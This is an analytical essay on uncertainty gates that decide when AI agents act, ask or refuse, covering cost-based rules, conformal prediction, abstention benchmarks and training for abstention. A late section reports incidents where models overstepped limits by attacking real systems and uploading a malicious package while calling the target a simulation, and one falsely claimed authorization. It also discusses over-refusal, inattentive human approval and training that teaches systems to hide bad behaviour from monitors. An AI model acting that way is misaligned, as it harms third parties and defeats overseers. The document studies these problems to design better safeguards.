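The agent should ask when the expected loss that an answer avoids exceeds the cost of asking. Let $L_{\text{act}}$ be the expected loss if the agent acts now, $L_{\text{abstain}}$ the expected loss if it does nothing, $L_{\text{after}}$ the expected loss that remains once it has an answer, and $q$ the cost of the question. Asking is the best choice when

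$$q \;<\; \min(L_{\text{act}},\,L_{\text{abstain}})-L_{\text{after}}.$$

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, proves a version of this rule for robots that can execute, question or refuse an instruction.

Suppose wrongly paying an invoice costs the firm 50, wrongly holding one costs 4, and asking a question costs 1. The agent knows that the firm has a rule but considers "pay" and "hold" equally likely. The expected loss is then 25 for paying and 2 for holding. A reply that reveals the rule removes the expected loss of 2, so the question is worth asking, and it is worth more if the reply also settles later invoices. If instead the clerks split evenly and the firm accepts either choice, neither choice loses anything, and the question wastes 1.

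Differences between people can still justify a stop when an action is irreversible. Suppose an agent proposes to permanently delete a former supplier's records, knowing that nine in ten managers would approve and one in ten would find it unacceptable. All its hypotheses give the same 10%, so the mutual information is zero and a gate based on it would let the agent proceed. Say the loss is 50 for an unacceptable deletion and 3 for keeping records the manager wanted deleted. The expected loss is then 5 for deleting and 2.7 for keeping. Asking the manager settles the matter for a loss of 1, so the agent should ask. If the records were easy to restore, so that the loss from an unwanted deletion was only 2, the expected loss from deleting would be 0.2 and the agent should go ahead.

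By Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' definition, the doubt about this manager is epistemic because one question would remove it, so a gate that modeled the individual manager would also stop here. But if the people who might object are customers named in the records, and the agent can't contact them, it can't reduce the uncertainty their disagreement creates, even though keeping the records still has the lower expected loss. A gate on epistemic uncertainty needs a second rule that limits the expected loss of acting to cover such cases.

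### How many reviews a better gate could save

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. A gate on output probability catches 70% of the wrong actions and wrongly flags 10% of the right ones. It flags 14 wrong actions and 98 right ones, 112 in all, so a reviewer finds one error for every eight flags. Now suppose half the false alarms come from legitimate differences between people, and a gate on epistemic uncertainty removes exactly those. It flags 63 actions, including the same 14 errors, so the reviewer finds one for every 4.5 flags. At five minutes per flag, the reviewer's work falls from about nine hours to about five.

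The figure of one half is an assumption, and nobody appears to have measured it for an agent at work. The saving also disappears quickly if the new signal is worse at finding errors. If it missed two of the 14 errors, the firm would save 51 reviews but have two more mistakes, which is a net loss if each mistake costs more than about 25 reviews.

Neither gate catches the other six errors. When every model in an ensemble assigns high probability to the same wrong action, both scores are low, so changing the signal won't help.

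### Robots that ask for help

This problem arose in robotics before it arose with language models, because a robot trained by imitation can break something as soon as it leaves the situations in its demonstrations. Some robots ask for help when the policies in an ensemble disagree. *SAFARI* (Di Palo and Johns, 2020) uses a network that learns to remove random noise from the states in the demonstrations. The network's error is low in familiar states and tends to be higher in new ones. A second network predicts the states that the robot's policy will lead to, and the robot averages the first network's error over them. When the average passes a threshold, the robot stops, and during training it also requests a demonstration. Robots trained this way did better than robots that received the same number of demonstrations in advance.

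This score stays low in a familiar state even if the demonstrators behave differently there, which a gate for clerks requires. But it detects only unfamiliar states, so an ordinary-looking invoice would pass even if it were covered by a rule the agent never learned.

KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots whose plans come from a language model, asks for help on the basis of *conformal prediction*. This technique replaces a single prediction with a set of candidates and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It needs $n$ past cases with known answers. For each case, one computes a score that is high when the model did badly, such as $s_i=1-p(y_i\mid x_i)$, where $p(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gave the right answer. If the tolerated share of misses is $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score. The set for a new case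 $x$ is

$$C(x)=\{\,y:\;p(y\mid x)\ge 1-\hat q\,\}.$$

It contains the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however poor the model's probabilities are. A poor model just produces larger sets.

Suppose a firm has 99 past invoices and tolerates 10% misses. The threshold is then the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the set contains every action to which the agent gives at least 25%. When the agent gives "pay" 80%, the set contains only "pay", and the agent pays the invoice. When it gives "pay" 50%, the set contains both actions, and the agent asks for help, because KnowNo does so whenever the set doesn't contain exactly one action.

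The guarantee covers all invoices together, including those the agent asks about. The agent will act alone and differ from the clerk who would have decided in at most 10% of all cases. But if it acts alone on only half the invoices, up to 20% of those actions can differ. The misses can also all fall on one rare kind of invoice. The guarantee also requires the new cases to come from the same source as the old ones, in the statistical sense that their order carries no information. It no longer holds when the firm takes on foreign suppliers or when fraudsters adapt to the gate. Derner adds that it limits how often the set misses the right answer, but not how much a miss costs.

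Conformal prediction doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty either. When clerks split evenly between two actions on an invoice, a prediction set with only one of them would miss half the clerks' decisions. The set must contain both actions to cover those decisions, so the agent asks a person every time.

### Choosing between acting, asking and refusing

CATWAY, which Derner published in November 2026, starts from the costs. The operator states what each response costs under each of four conditions.

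| Response | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot then chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. Comparing the first two rows shows that executing beats asking only if

$$p_{\text{clear}}\;>\;5\,p_{\text{ambiguous}}+2\,p_{\text{infeasible}}+18\,p_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

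If the only doubt is whether an instruction is unsafe, the robot acts without asking only when the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. If the only doubt is whether the robot can carry it out, 67% is enough. An operator can make the robot ask more often, without retraining it, by raising the penalty for unsafe actions.

CATWAY has a language model classify the instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk once. A logistic regression, fitted on 432 labeled household instructions, then estimates the four probabilities from these answers. Derner tested CATWAY with Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. The table gives the average loss per instruction. Its new domains are an assembly cell and a delivery robot, and TRUST-NAV is a set of smart-home instructions by other researchers.

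| Method | Model answers per decision | Household | New domains | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal sets | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Prompt that asks for a decision | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Agent that plans without a gate | 1 | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model, but the other methods executed very few. It had lower loss but asked more questions. It executed 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the prompt that asks for a decision. The comparison with the prompts is uneven because CATWAY used labeled examples and the prompts had none. Conformal sets fitted on the same examples did about as well as CATWAY outside the household. Stating the costs in the prompt worked nearly as well as CATWAY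 for some models, mostly those that reasoned first.

A gate that relies only on repeated sampling can end up never executing clear instructions. The ten classifications agreed completely on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model. A gate that uses only these votes adds a constant $\nu$ to each count to leave some probability for conditions that no vote named. After ten votes for "clear", the rule above permits execution only if $10+\nu>25\nu$, so $\nu$ must be below 5/12. For two of the six model configurations, the value fitted on household data was slightly higher, and the gate never executed a clear instruction. In the new domains, Gemma 4 without reasoning voted unanimously for "clear" 42 times and was right every time, but the gate asked about all 42. Adding the graded ratings prevented this failure.

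CATWAY shows how to set thresholds but doesn't test whether an epistemic signal improves them, because it uses only the model's own outputs as inputs. Derner also left out ambiguous instructions that involved choosing between interchangeable tableware, since a sensible assistant would just pick one. In those cases, a gate must detect that people would accept several actions. The tests covered decisions about written instructions, and no robot carried out the instructions.

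### Whether models stop when they should

A model can also decide by itself to abstain. But *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of questions that models shouldn't answer, that even strong reasoning models often answer them.

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, ran a similar test on models that plan for robots. They wrote 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or query, each paired with one of 1,250 photographs. Some instructions mention an object that isn't there, some could refer to several objects, and others are impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for robots, abstained on 16.5%. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object was missing but only 2.6% when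 several objects fit. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 models abstain less, possibly because it helped them devise workarounds.

A prompt that explicitly permits abstention, together with examples, raised the abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% for the robot model and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The low rates therefore partly reflect how the models interpreted their instructions. But every instruction in the test calls for abstention, so a model that always refused would score 100%. In real use, most requests can go ahead. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) showed 50 people videos of rooms and reviewed 500 of the questions they asked a robot. About 32% of the questions could not be answered from the available evidence. A useful test also has to include answerable questions and count how often the robot declines them.

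The 2.6% also depends on the benchmark's judgment of when a robot should have asked. GPT-5.4's most common failure to abstain was picking one of several objects that fit the instruction. If someone asks for "the wooden block" and there are three, some people want the robot to ask which one and others are happy with any of them, but the benchmark always counts picking one as an error.

### Training a model to stop

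*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to training that rewards only success. The model learns to guess because a guess might earn a reward and abstaining never does. One correction is to give 1 for success, 0 for an error and some value $c$ in between for abstaining. A model that maximizes this reward should attempt a task only when its chance of success exceeds $c$. In practice, standard training often collapsed into a model that always abstained. As a model comes to abstain almost every time, it loses the training signal that could change its behavior.

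Arora and colleagues instead maximize

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\,\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error on a task. The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so always abstaining is no longer a comfortable resting place. The formula also changes what $c$ means. Suppose a model succeeds with probability $s$ whenever it attempts a task. If $s$ is at least $c$, the best policy is always to attempt it. Otherwise the best policy is to attempt it with probability $(1-c)/(1-s)$, which keeps the chance of an error at $1-c$.

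On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting ($c=0.8$) cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems, while successes fell by 3.1 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The model therefore abstained on at least 73% of the problems. It learned this from the outcomes alone, without labels marking which problems were too hard.

Mathematics problems have one right answer. If a firm trained its agent this way and rewarded it for matching one clerk's recorded decision, the agent would learn to abstain on many evenly split invoices when $c$ is high. To avoid this, the firm would need to reward any decision its people would accept.

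Xie and colleagues trained smaller agents to state why they were stopping. The agents answer merchants' questions in a shop assistant already in use, and a larger model coordinates them. When an agent can't handle a request, it reports that the request is ambiguous, lacks information, needs a function the agent doesn't have, or belongs to another agent. The coordinator can then ask the merchant or send the request elsewhere. This raised the share of acceptable responses from 68.5% to 78.9%. The training examples came from past requests that several language models had sorted into these categories, so no uncertainty score was involved. The result supports separating reasons for stopping, because each reason leads to a different next step.

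### How people answer

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to obtain a password or other access, and 11% to request approval. Many of these stops concerned things that only the user could supply. A language model classified the stops, and Anthropic warns that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

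Users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and long-standing users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so at least some of them are still monitoring the agent.

Manual approval is a weak safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the company tested how carefully people read them. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same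 commands. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and testers may care less about an exercise than about their own files. The classifier also judges whether an action is harmful, not whether the agent is unsure.

If the reviewer of the 112 flags were as inattentive as these testers, the gate's 14 correct flags would prevent about two errors. Reducing the flags to 63 could then do more than save time, because people may read more carefully when they get fewer requests and more of them are justified. Anthropic's data fit this idea but don't prove it. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they pay attention when a question is substantial.

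Some actions, such as irreversible ones, deserve a review regardless of any score. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a person reviewing every irreversible action would read about eight requests per 1,000 actions.

### Agents that discounted the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while describing its surroundings as a simulation.

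The evidence against that description was strong. Anthropic showed the outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. In a replay, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1% or 2%. Under the decision rule, even a 5% chance of attacking strangers' computers is ample reason to stop and ask.

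The model wasn't more careful when it expressed doubt more often. At one point in the replays, added evidence made it much more likely to note that the target might be real (88% of runs, up from about 11%), but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real kept it from uploading the package by the original route. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company. When questioned in a replay, it put the chance that it was authorized at 95%. When asked who had given permission, it conceded that it wasn't authorized.

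These probabilities show that a model's stated confidence can shift with the wording of a question and the actions it has already taken. They come from replays, so they don't show what an uncertainty score would have been during the incidents or whether gating on it would have helped. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can also pick up the model's bias. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the reasoning, and about 50% when given only the actions and their results. Designers of a gate could run the same comparison by scoring each action with and without the agent's reasoning.

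The incidents also show that an agent needs a usable way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end its task after its target became unreachable, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, in which it also attacked someone else's system. When Anthropic replayed a different incident and told the model it could end the task without penalty, the model did so every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

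### What could weaken a gate

Unfamiliar inputs are the most common threat to a gate's reliability. A threshold fitted on last year's invoices may be wrong for this year's, as the vote-only gate's threshold was when the gate moved from households to new domains. The models in an ensemble may also all make the same mistake on a new kind of invoice. A firm can track the share of flagged actions that people approve unchanged, since a rise suggests that the gate now flags too many actions. Finding errors that the gate missed is harder, and requires people to review a random sample of the actions it let through.

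An adversary can look for requests on which the agent is confidently wrong, or send so many doubtful ones that reviewers stop reading. Random checks and a limit on the loss from any single action reduce the harm without depending on the uncertainty score.

The signal may also become less reliable if developers train against it. An agent rewarded for completing tasks without a flag can earn that reward by learning the firm's rules, but also by producing confident outputs or activations without learning anything. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, similarly argue that training on a monitor's verdicts may teach a system to hide bad behavior instead of dropping it. They treat uncertainty estimates as an aid to other safeguards. They also distinguish mistakes, in which a system doesn't know that it is causing harm, from misalignment, in which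 it does. A gate on epistemic uncertainty is suited to mistakes, but it may miss misalignment, because an agent that knows people would object and acts anyway may not be uncertain.

Developers can test for the training problem with pairs of human decisions held out of training. If the agent raises fewer flags over time, it has learned something as long as its predictions also move closer to what people do. If the predictions stay as far off as before, the training has damaged the gate.
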